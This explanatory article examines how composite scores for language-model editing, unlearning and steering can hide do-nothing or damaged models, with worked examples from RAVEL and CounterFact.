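# Composite scores for model editing, unlearning and steering: what they hide and how to report results

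## What is being scored: edits, unlearning and steering

Model editing, unlearning and steering are targeted interventions, meant to change one fact, body of knowledge or behaviour in a trained language model and nothing else. They work by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Editing replaces one fact with another, unlearning removes a body of knowledge, and steering pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction while it runs. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact, remove a private person's details or stop a habit of flattering users, and retraining the whole model for each such change would cost far too much.

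Testing such an intervention means checking whether the intended change happened and whether the model otherwise still works as before. Papers and leaderboards often combine the two results into a single composite score, using a mean, a product or some other rule. Some of these rules give a respectable score to an intervention that did nothing, or to one that ruined the model.

### One example of each intervention

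The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit that changes the answer to "Paris". The editing method, ROME, treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table, in which a vector representing the subject (the key) retrieves a vector encoding what the model has stored about it (the value). ROME computes the key for "Space Needle" from the layer's activations on short texts ending in that name. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict "Paris", and adjusts the layer's weights so that the key retrieves the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the edit works, the model places the Space Needle in Paris however someone words the question, and still places other Seattle landmarks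 in Seattle.

For unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a test from 200 invented authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each one, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in (historical fiction), and trained models on all 4,000 pairs. A model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about those authors form the forget set, and the questions about the rest form the retain set. The simplest method they tried, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the correct answers on the forget set become less likely. The ideal result is the retain-only model, which is trained in the same way but without the forget set. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) sets the same ideal for a model's original training data, and adds that unlearning should take much less computation than retraining.

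Steering leaves the weights as they are. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer hands the next a vector *h* that represents the text so far. A simple steering method adds a second vector on the way:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the steering vector, a direction that stands for some concept or behaviour, and *α* sets how strongly it is applied. At *α* = 0 the model is unmodified, and a negative *α* steers in the opposite direction. A common way to compute *v*, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the model's activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, gives the Golden Gate Bridge as a sample concept. The steered model should bring the bridge into its replies to ordinary instructions while still following those instructions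 in fluent prose.

### Efficacy, generalization and preservation

Efficacy is how fully the intended change took effect on the prompts that the intervention targeted. Generalization is how well the change holds on rewordings of those prompts. Preservation is how well the intervention avoids changing what should stay the same. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives an example query for each, using an edit to the fictional universe of Superman. The efficacy query asks which universe Superman belongs to, the generalization query asks in which universe Superman exists, and the preservation query asks who holds the record for home runs in Major League Baseball.

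Each field has its own names for these measures.

| Measure | Model editing | Unlearning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | efficacy | forget quality; memorization (lower is better, unless inverted) | concept score; target efficacy |
| Generalization | generalization; paraphrase score | seldom a separate score | seldom a separate score |
| Preservation | specificity; locality; neighborhood score | model utility; retain performance | instruct and fluency scores; side effects (lower is better) |

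Papers can also use the same name for different tests. Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and *FisherEdit* (2026) still uses a version of that test. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* requires the new answer to be the most probable. If an edit is meant to change "Seattle" to "Paris", a model that ranks "Portland" first, "Paris" second and "Seattle" third would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one.

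Differences in how tests measure preservation matter more for composites. Some tests check whether the model still gives its earlier answer, so the unmodified model scores 100% by construction. Others check whether the answer matches the dataset's, so the unmodified model's score depends on what it already knew, which can be little. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that only about a third of the preservation questions sampled from ZsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset, had reference answers consistent with what Llama 3 8B knew before any edit. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a ZsRE preservation score of 41.6 out of 100 for their unedited model and higher scores for several edited ones, up to 49.9. They point out that the measure counts newly correct answers along with retained ones, so a higher score need not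 mean that an editor disturbed less.

### Why the measures pull against each other

The weights and activations that carry one fact or behaviour also serve others, so a change strong enough to take hold everywhere it should tends to spill over. Many unlearning methods write this conflict into the quantity they minimize, which *LEAF-OPD* (2026) gives in general form:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> + *λ* · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

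The first term falls as the model unlearns the forget set, the second falls as it better preserves the retain set, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. In the experiments in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), raising *λ* generally improved retention and weakened forgetting.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports results for three standard unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which initially scored about 50 out of 100 on both the forget set and the retain set. KL had no detectable effect on the retain set, but it lowered the forget-set score by only 2.0 points. GD lowered the forget-set score by 6.3 points and the retain-set score by 1.5, while NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. For each point lost on the forget set, the model lost about a quarter of a point on the retain set under GD and more than two thirds of a point under NPO.

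In editing, the conflict is sharpest between generalization and preservation. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new facts, it favoured the new answer on every original prompt and on 96.6% of the rewordings. But on prompts about neighbouring subjects, it favoured the correct answer over the new one in only 10.3% of cases, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. Limiting how far the weights could move kept that figure at 78.6%, but the model then favoured the new answer on only 47.9% of the rewordings.

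For steering, the strength *α* controls the trade-off between the two goals. Wu and colleagues found that raising *α* lowered the instruct score, which rates how well a reply relates to the instruction, for every method whose strength they varied. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines. In the methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with efficacy. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), strong steering can push activations outside their normal range, and the text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

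This tendency has exceptions. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved measures they did not target. Cai and colleagues' editor reached 99.5% efficacy on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of deliberately false facts, while preservation fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. A good composite has to reflect results like this one.

### Why authors want one number

When methods are scored on two measures, often none is best on both. If method A produces more change and method B does less damage, ranking them on a leaderboard requires deciding how much damage to accept for each unit of change, and a composite formula has that decision built in.

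Tuning requires the same kind of decision far more often. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods and gave each 27 trials with different settings. They picked settings by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one with the best composite on half of the test instructions, and reported results on the other half. Even within a single run, researchers have to choose a checkpoint. Maini and colleagues followed their models through successive passes over the forget set and saw two methods zigzag, first forgetting more while utility collapsed, then recovering utility while the forgetting faded.

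In these cases, researchers use the composite score both to choose the model and to grade it. If the formula penalizes damage too little, tuning will favor damaged models, and the published result will come from one of them.

One alternative to a composite score is to plot forgetting against utility, as Maini and colleagues do. They argue that unlearning is best judged on both axes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead limits the loss of general capability to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and takes the strongest steering effect within that limit.

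### Five ways to combine two scores

Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The arithmetic mean adds the measures and divides by their number *n*. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the *n*-th root. The harmonic mean divides *n* by the sum of their reciprocals, and by convention equals 0 if any measure is 0. The product multiplies them without taking a root. The minimum is the lowest measure. For an intervention that scores 1.0 on one of two measures and 0.2 on the other, the results are as follows.

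| Rule | Formula for two measures | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*x* + *y*) / 2 | 1.2 / 2 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | √(*xy*) | √0.2 | 0.45 |
| Harmonic mean | 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*) | 0.4 / 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Product | *xy* | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | min(*x*, *y*) | the lower of 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.20 |

The same two measurements can therefore give a score from 0.20 to 0.60 depending on the rule, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the score. The product needs extra care because it shrinks as measures are added. Two scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.81, while the other four rules give 0.9.

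Cai and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Meng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, as do Maini and colleagues, who chose it because they did not want low scores to get "averaged out".

All five rules are symmetric in their basic form, so swapping the efficacy and preservation scores doesn't change the result. A model with efficacy 1.0 and preservation 0.2, which has changed as intended but lost most of what it should have kept, gets the same composite score as a model with efficacy 0.2 and preservation 1.0, which has barely changed.

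### The do-nothing control and the wrecked model

Two extreme cases make these weaknesses easy to test. The do-nothing control is the unmodified model, scored as if an intervention had been applied. It should have almost no efficacy and as much preservation as the test allows. For steering, it is the run at *α* = 0. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes that run to catch differences caused by the software serving the model, and Raj keeps it among the candidates so that the unsteered model can be selected when no steered candidate improves efficacy enough to justify its side effects.

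A wrecked model is so damaged that its outputs are constant, random or incoherent. Such models turn up in ordinary experiments. Meng and colleagues used a rival editing method to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, and the edited model produced a passage that ended by repeating the word "medicine" over and over. Maini and colleagues put a Llama-2-7B model through two rounds of unlearning, and it answered a question about an invented author with a sentence that trailed off into "running running running".

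If efficacy counts wrong answers on the forget set as successes, a model so damaged that it can no longer answer anything gets a perfect efficacy score. It can also score above zero on preservation, since random answers to four-option questions are right 25% of the time.

In published results, these cases can score close to each other and to real interventions. Under Meng and colleagues' harmonic mean, the unedited GPT-J scored 23.6 out of 100. The fine-tuned GPT-J that got nearly 90% of neighbouring facts wrong, and whose text had become much more repetitive, scored 25.5. ROME scored 91.5, so both failures were far below the success but had nearly the same score. The arithmetic mean that Cai and colleagues use leaves a smaller gap between an unedited model and an edited one. On ZsRE, their unedited model scored 38.3 and the weakest editing method scored 49.3, so the model had more than three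 quarters of that method's score before any editing.

Whether a composite score can distinguish a success from a do-nothing control or a wrecked model depends on how it combines its component measures, what the control and the wrecked model score on those measures, and how high the successes score.

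## Testing a composite formula with extreme cases

Anyone can check a composite formula for these weaknesses without running a model. They can work out what the do-nothing control and the wrecked model would score on each component measure, put those numbers into the formula, and compare the results with the composite scores that papers report for real interventions.

The main unknown for the do-nothing control is *e*₀, its efficacy before any change. Its preservation is 1 if the tests compare the model's answers with its own earlier answers. The unknown for the wrecked model is its preservation score *c*, which is often the chance level. The wrecked model's efficacy is 1 in an unlearning test that counts every wrong answer as forgetting. In an editing test that requires one particular new answer, its efficacy is close to 0, so its composite will usually be low under any rule. The calculations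 below assume the harder case, an efficacy of 1.

### The arithmetic mean

Suppose a composite is the arithmetic mean of *m* efficacy terms and *k* preservation terms, with any generalization scores among the efficacy terms. The extreme cases then score as follows:

do-nothing control: (*m*·*e*₀ + *k*) / (*m* + *k*)

wrecked model: (*m* + *k*·*c*) / (*m* + *k*)

With *e*₀ = 0 and one term of each kind, the do-nothing control scores 0.5. Extra preservation terms raise its score. If a thorough benchmark tested neighbouring facts, general knowledge and fluency separately, the control would score 3/4, or 0.75. An intervention that succeeded on 60% of its targets and scored 0.8 on each of the three preservation tests would get the same score, since (0.6 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.75.

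In general, an intervention with average efficacy *e* and average preservation *p* beats the do-nothing control only if

*m*(*e* − *e*₀) > *k*(1 − *p*)

When the composite is a plain average of one efficacy term and three preservation terms, a method has to gain more than three points of efficacy for each point of average preservation it loses to beat the unmodified model. A benchmark designer who adds preservation tests out of caution therefore makes the unmodified model harder to beat.

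Extra efficacy terms have the opposite effect. With three of them and one preservation term, the do-nothing control falls to 0.25, but a wrecked model with *c* = 0 rises to 0.75. When *e*₀ and *c* are both 0, the two scores are *k*/(*m* + *k*) and *m*/(*m* + *k*), which add up to 1. If *e*₀ or *c* is above 0, the sum is greater than 1. Unequal weights only move credit from one extreme case to the other, so no arithmetic mean of the raw scores, weighted or unweighted, can put both below 0.5.

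### Compensation between scores

Economists and statisticians who rank countries face the same choice of formula. An OECD handbook by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) covers composite indicators that compare countries in areas such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development. In this literature, a rule is compensatory if a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) class the arithmetic mean as compensatory, and give the geometric mean and the minimum as examples of rules that allow only partial compensation or none.

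They also discuss the power mean, which turns this choice into a single number *r*:

*M*ᵣ = ((*x*₁ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ) / *n*)^(1/*r*)

The power mean with exponent *r* is the arithmetic mean at *r* = 1 and the harmonic mean at *r* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0 and the minimum as *r* falls towards minus infinity. The lower *r* is, the less a good score can make up for a bad one.

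Some compensation is reasonable, since most users would accept a slight loss of general knowledge in return for an unlearning method that removes twice as much of the forget set. The arithmetic mean, however, trades one component for another at a constant rate. Losing the last ten points of preservation, which separate a badly damaged model from a useless one, lowers the score by the same amount as losing the first ten. In a country ranking, strong innovation might fairly offset a poor environmental record even at the extremes, because a country can benefit from either one without the other. But an intervention that changes nothing has no value, however well it preserves the model.

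### The harmonic mean

Under the harmonic mean, the do-nothing control scores

(*m* + *k*) / (*m*/*e*₀ + *k*)

which is 0 when *e*₀ is 0, however many preservation terms there are. The wrecked model scores (*m* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*/*c*), which is also 0 when *c* is 0. This is a real advantage over the arithmetic mean, but it fades quickly as the weak score rises. Three scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 3/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. An intervention with two perfect scores that fails half the time on the third measure would thus look fairly good.

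The table shows the composite when one score is weak and all the others are perfect. It applies to a do-nothing control if the composite has only one efficacy term, and to a wrecked model if the composite has only one preservation term.

| Rule | Number of scores | Weak score 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
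| Geometric mean | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | any | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If one of four scores is 0.5 and the other three are 1, the harmonic mean is 0.80 and the arithmetic mean is 0.88, so the choice between them hardly matters. The harmonic mean of *n* scores cannot exceed *n* times the lowest score. This limit is useful with two scores, but with four scores and a lowest score of 0.25, the limit is 1, which the mean could not exceed anyway.

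Differentiating the harmonic mean shows where it is strict. If one score *x* changes slightly while the others stay the same, the harmonic mean *H* changes by

*H*² / (*n*·*x*²)

times as much. The arithmetic mean changes by 1/*n* times as much wherever *x* stands. For the scores 1, 1 and 0.5, the harmonic mean's sensitivity to the weak score is 0.75, compared with 0.33 for the arithmetic mean. If the weak score is 0.05 instead, the sensitivity is about 2.5, and it approaches 3 as the score nears zero. Between two equal scores, however, the harmonic mean trades one point for one point, just as the arithmetic mean does. It resists compensation only when the scores are far apart, and it sinks only when one of them is close to zero.

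A wrecked model can still score above zero on a multiple-choice preservation test, because random guessing gets some answers right. Suppose such a model has perfect efficacy and the composite is the harmonic mean of efficacy and that one test. If the model guesses at random, the composite is 0.40 when each question has four options (a chance level of 25%) and 0.67 when each has two (50%). The harmonic mean would therefore give little protection to a researcher who chose it to catch damaged models.

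The same thing can happen with the efficacy term. If an unlearning benchmark defines efficacy as the share of forget-set questions that the model gets wrong, a model that knew only half of the answers before unlearning has *e*₀ = 0.5. Its do-nothing score is 0.67 with one preservation term and 0.80 with three. The less a model initially knows about the forget set, the less there is to unlearn and the higher the score before unlearning starts.

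### Averaging before or after combining

Most evaluations cover many cases, such as hundreds of edits or steered replies. A researcher can average each measure over all cases and then combine the averages, or combine the measures for each case and then average the results. The order makes no difference for an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, but it can determine the result for a harmonic mean.

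Suppose each reply gets two scores from 0 to 2, one for showing a concept and one for following the instruction. Half of the replies score 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction because they discuss only the concept. The other half score 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction because steering had no effect on them. Both averages are 1, so the harmonic mean of the averages is also 1, even though no reply succeeded at both. If we instead calculate the harmonic mean for each reply and then average the results, we get 0. Wu and colleagues combine the scores reply by reply in their steering benchmark, which avoids this problem.

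Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, analysed the same ambiguity in classifier scoring. A classifier's precision for a class is the share of the items it put in that class that belong there, and its recall is the share of the class's items that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Opitz and Burst found that papers used "macro F1" to mean either the average of the F1 scores of all classes or the F1 of the average precision and average recall. They proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average F1 and can be higher by as much as 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 items right, and the F1 of its averages is 0.505 while its average F1 is 0.020.

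Their proof gives the size of the gap, and the algebra works for any pairs of non-negative scores. For *N* cases with scores *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, leaving out cases where both are 0, the harmonic mean of the averages exceeds the average of the harmonic means by

(1 / (*N*·Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ))) · Σᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ*y*ᵢ)² / ((*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ))

The gap is never negative because of the squares. It is zero when the two scores have the same ratio in every case, and largest when half of the cases are perfect on only the first measure and the other half are perfect on only the second.

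The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In a small example by Opitz and Burst, biasing a classifier towards one class raised the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the average F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of the averages can't be split into a contribution from each class, so a reader can't trace a high score back to the classes that produced it.

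Combining the two scores case by case requires having both for each case. A steered reply has both, and so does an edit if the benchmark attaches preservation prompts to each edit. Unlearning usually doesn't produce such pairs, because the forget and retain sets contain different questions and a single intervention affects both sets.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used an arithmetic mean of this kind to compare interpretability methods, which are used to study how a model represents information. The task is to find the part of a model's activations that represents one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and no other attribute. The interventions change activations temporarily, as in steering, but the scoring problem is the same.

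The test works by swapping. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces the part of its activations that supposedly represents the continent with the corresponding part from a text about Tokyo. If the method has found the right part, the model should now answer "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to that of the other entity. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct. The composite, called Disentangle, is

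½ (Cause + Isolation)

A method that swaps nothing has a Cause score near 0. Its Isolation score equals the model's accuracy, which is high because Huang and colleagues selected entities and prompts on which their model, Llama2-7B, was right about 95% of the time. The method would therefore have a Disentangle score of about 48 out of 100. A perfect swap of all attributes at once would score about 50, with a high Cause score and an Isolation score near 0.

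Several of the published scores are no higher than the score for doing nothing. On entities the methods had not been trained on, swapping the entire activation vector scored 40.5, and principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, scored 39.5. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large set of features of which few are active at once, scored 48.6. The best method, MDAS, learns directions that change the target attribute while leaving the others alone. It scored 60.1, about 12 points above doing nothing on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 100.

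The results for single attributes are more troubling, because when every method fails, the composite ranks them largely by how little they disturb other attributes. None of the seven methods could change the birth years of unfamiliar Nobel laureates. Their Cause scores were between 0.3 and 2.3, but their Disentangle scores ranged from 16.6 to 49.5. The highest Disentangle score was for DBM, a method that learns which individual numbers in the activations to swap. DBM had the lowest Cause score, 0.3, but its Isolation score of 98.6 raised the composite.

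On verbs, MDAS also benefited from changing little. Its Cause score was only 8.8, but its Isolation score was 90.2, which gave it a composite of 49.5. DBM changed the target attribute far more often, with a Cause score of 71.2, but it also changed most other attributes, and its composite was 43.4. Neither method separated the attributes. Huang and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the highest Disentangle score on a development set, so when an attribute was hard to isolate, tuning could favour a setting that did almost nothing.

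A harmonic mean would have exposed these cases, but only if it was calculated for each attribute before averaging across attributes. The sparse autoencoder's results on verbs are close to the worst case that Opitz and Burst describe, because it changed almost nothing for two attributes and almost everything for the other two.

| Verb attribute | Isolation | Cause | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
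|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 93.4 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 6.7 |
| Past tense | 15.4 | 87.3 | 51.4 | 26.2 |
| Pronunciation | 85.4 | 3.0 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| Singular form | 14.3 | 82.3 | 48.3 | 24.4 |
| Average | 52.1 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 15.8 |

The average Isolation and Cause scores are 52.1 and 44.0. Their harmonic mean is 47.7, nearly the same as their arithmetic mean, but calculating the harmonic mean for each of the four attributes and then averaging gives 15.8. Someone who saw only the two average scores might conclude that the method worked about half the time on each measure, when it isolated none of the four attributes.

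### RAVEL in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks adopted this score. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight metrics, one of which is the average of RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores. They used 7,000 examples, split equally between the two goals, to train a mask that chooses which of an autoencoder's features to swap. A more flexible method that they trained on the same task as a practical ceiling reached 0.87. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, the useful range is only 0.37 wide, and an autoencoder that scores 0.69 is about halfway up it.

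Other metrics in the same suite handle the extreme cases better. One tests whether removing some of an autoencoder's features can rid a classifier of a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify a profession. Its score is

(*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>) / (*A*<sub>best</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>)

where the three terms are the classifier's accuracy after the removal, its accuracy before, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. Removing nothing scores exactly 0, which makes this an anchored score. Another metric removes the features associated with one class and subtracts the average loss of accuracy on other classes from the loss on that class. Removing nothing again scores 0, and so does damage that lowers accuracy equally everywhere. For unlearning, Karvonen and colleagues first discard every setting that brings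 accuracy on unrelated questions down to 0.99 or below, and then look for the most forgetting among the rest. This is a gate, and it excludes wrecked models outright.

Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge their eight metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could obscure trade-offs. The same objection applies to the equal weights in the RAVEL score.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, uses RAVEL's questions about cities but reports no explicit composite. It measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that it should. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets, and half ask about something else. An unmodified model therefore gets at least half of the pairs right, because the answer to those should stay the same. A single accuracy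 over such a test set is a weighted arithmetic mean of Cause and Isolation, with the weights set by the mix of test cases.

The do-nothing score is the share of cases that require no change. In the benchmark's addition task, the swap targets the carried digit. Half of the pairs always require a different answer, and the other half are random pairs that require one about half the time. Doing nothing is therefore correct on about a quarter of all pairs.

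### Measured scores for doing nothing

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) added controls to the same benchmark while testing their own new method. One control swaps as many directions as the trained methods do, but chooses them at random. It scored 26% on the addition task, close to the expected 25%.

On the RAVEL questions, the random swap's average score over each model's layers was highest for continents, at 61% and 62% on the two models tested, and lowest for countries, at 50% and 51%. This is probably because two cities share a continent more often than a country, so even a question about the target attribute sometimes requires no change.

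These controls change the meaning of the published scores. The random swap beat a swap of the whole activation vector in all six combinations of model and attribute, and it beat sparse autoencoder features in four. At their best layer, however, the autoencoder features were ahead in five of the six combinations and tied in the other. DAS, the strongest of the benchmark's own methods, averaged 57% for countries on Gemma-2, 7 points above the random swap.

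On other tasks, Muratore and Mathis scored the unmodified model directly. In a set of multiple-choice questions, the swap targets the position of the correct option. The test has three groups of question pairs. The two questions in a pair differ in the position of the correct option, in the letters that label the options, or in both. If only the letters differ, the position is the same, so the answer should not change. The unmodified model is therefore right on that group and wrong on the other two, and it scored 33.3%.

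The widest spread came from a task in which GPT-2 finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once. Experimenters can target either the repeated name's position or its identity.

| Intervention | Accuracy when targeting position | Accuracy when targeting identity |
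|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Random swap | 40.5% | 99.4% |
| Swap of the whole vector | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| DAS, as rerun by Muratore and Mathis | 79.0% | 98.8% |
| Their own method | 80.1% | 99.7% |

Changing the identity never changes which name is correct, so the unmodified model gets a perfect score that no method can beat. Muratore and Mathis therefore name no winner on accuracy for identity. The method's 99.7% for identity might look like a success on its own. The same method's 80.1% for position is meaningful because it is 47 points above the unmodified model's score.

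The benchmark's official measure on this task is the squared difference between the model's preference for one name over the other and the preference it should have, so lower is better. For identity, the unmodified model scored 5.39, a random swap 3.69, and the trained methods between 2.08 and 3.26. This measure separates the trained methods from the unmodified model, which accuracy can't do, but its scores mean little without those two controls because no fixed value on the scale represents failure.

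### When a composite hides an extreme case

A composite can hide a do-nothing control under any of these conditions:

- The formula is an arithmetic mean, and preservation carries half of the weight or more.
- The formula is a harmonic or geometric mean, but the unmodified model's efficacy is well above zero. Extra preservation terms make this worse.
- The score is a single accuracy, and many of the test cases require no change.

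It can hide a wrecked model under these:

- Any wrong or altered answer counts towards efficacy, and the formula is an arithmetic mean in which efficacy carries half of the weight or more.
- Any wrong or altered answer counts towards efficacy, and the formula is a harmonic or geometric mean, but the preservation tests have chance levels of 25% or 50%. Extra efficacy terms make this worse.

A composite score can hide that a method left some cases untouched and ruined the rest if the formula is an arithmetic mean, or if the researcher averages each measure over all cases before combining them.

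## Scores for edited facts

In 2022, Meng and colleagues published the editing method ROME along with CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits, and a composite score for it. Researchers still use the score. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports it, and *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version on models such as Qwen3-8B.

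### The CounterFact score

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each with one false statement to edit into the model, such as that Honda makes the iPad. Each record also has two rewordings of the statement, three openings for the model to continue in free text, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. The iPhone 11 is a neighbour of the iPad because Apple makes both. Meng and colleagues chose false statements because earlier benchmarks often tested new answers that the model was already likely to give, which made editing look easier than it was.

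Three measures compare the probability of the new answer with the probability of the old one:

- The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score (PS) is the same share on the rewordings.
- The neighborhood score (NS) is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the old answer is still more probable.

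The composite, *S*, is their harmonic mean:

*S* = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

Meng and colleagues also report two measures of the free text that are not included in *S*. One is the entropy of the text's word sequences, which drops when the text repeats itself. The other, consistency, compares its vocabulary with that of reference texts about subjects that really have the new property.

An unedited model scores above 0 on ES and below 100 on NS. GPT-J already assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 16.3% of records, and it gets 17% of the neighbour comparisons wrong.

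A wrecked model can score higher than the unedited GPT-J's 23.6. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a model with random preferences would score about 50 on all three measures, and *S* would also be about 50. A model that ignores its prompt can get the same result. The neighbour prompts compare the same two answers as the edited prompt, so a model with constant outputs favours the same answer throughout a record. If it favours the new answer in a share *q* of the records, ES and PS are both *q*, NS is 1 − *q*, and

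*S* = 3*q*(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

The score is 0.50 at *q* = 0.5 and peaks at about 0.51 at *q* = 0.59. A model that no longer responds to its input can therefore score twice as high as GPT-J did before any edit.

### Single edits in 2022

Meng and colleagues made each edit separately, using 2,000 records for GPT-J and 7,500 for GPT-2 XL. Recomputing *S* from the three measures reproduces every published score to within 0.1. The last column shows the arithmetic mean, which Meng and colleagues did not report.

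| Model | Editor | ES | PS | NS | *S* | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
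| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | KN | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | KE-CF | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 67.5 |
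| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

KN changes the weights tied to a few selected neurons. KE and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight changes for an edit, and the versions marked CF were trained on CounterFact itself.

The harmonic mean reveals failures that the arithmetic mean hides. Fine-tuning GPT-J has an arithmetic mean of 69.0, slightly above MEND's, even though it spread the false answer to nearly 90% of neighbour prompts. On GPT-2 XL, MEND, KE-CF and MEND-CF all have an arithmetic mean of 67.5. Their harmonic means are 57.9, 18.1 and 14.9 respectively, because the model still preferred the correct answer on 38% of neighbour prompts after MEND, but on 7% or less after the other two.

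KE-CF and MEND-CF rank below the unedited GPT-2 XL, which seems fair because they corrupt more than nine in ten neighbouring facts. But fine-tuned GPT-J has much the same fault and ranks 1.9 points above unedited GPT-J. How such failures rank depends on details such as how often the unedited model happened to prefer the false answer.

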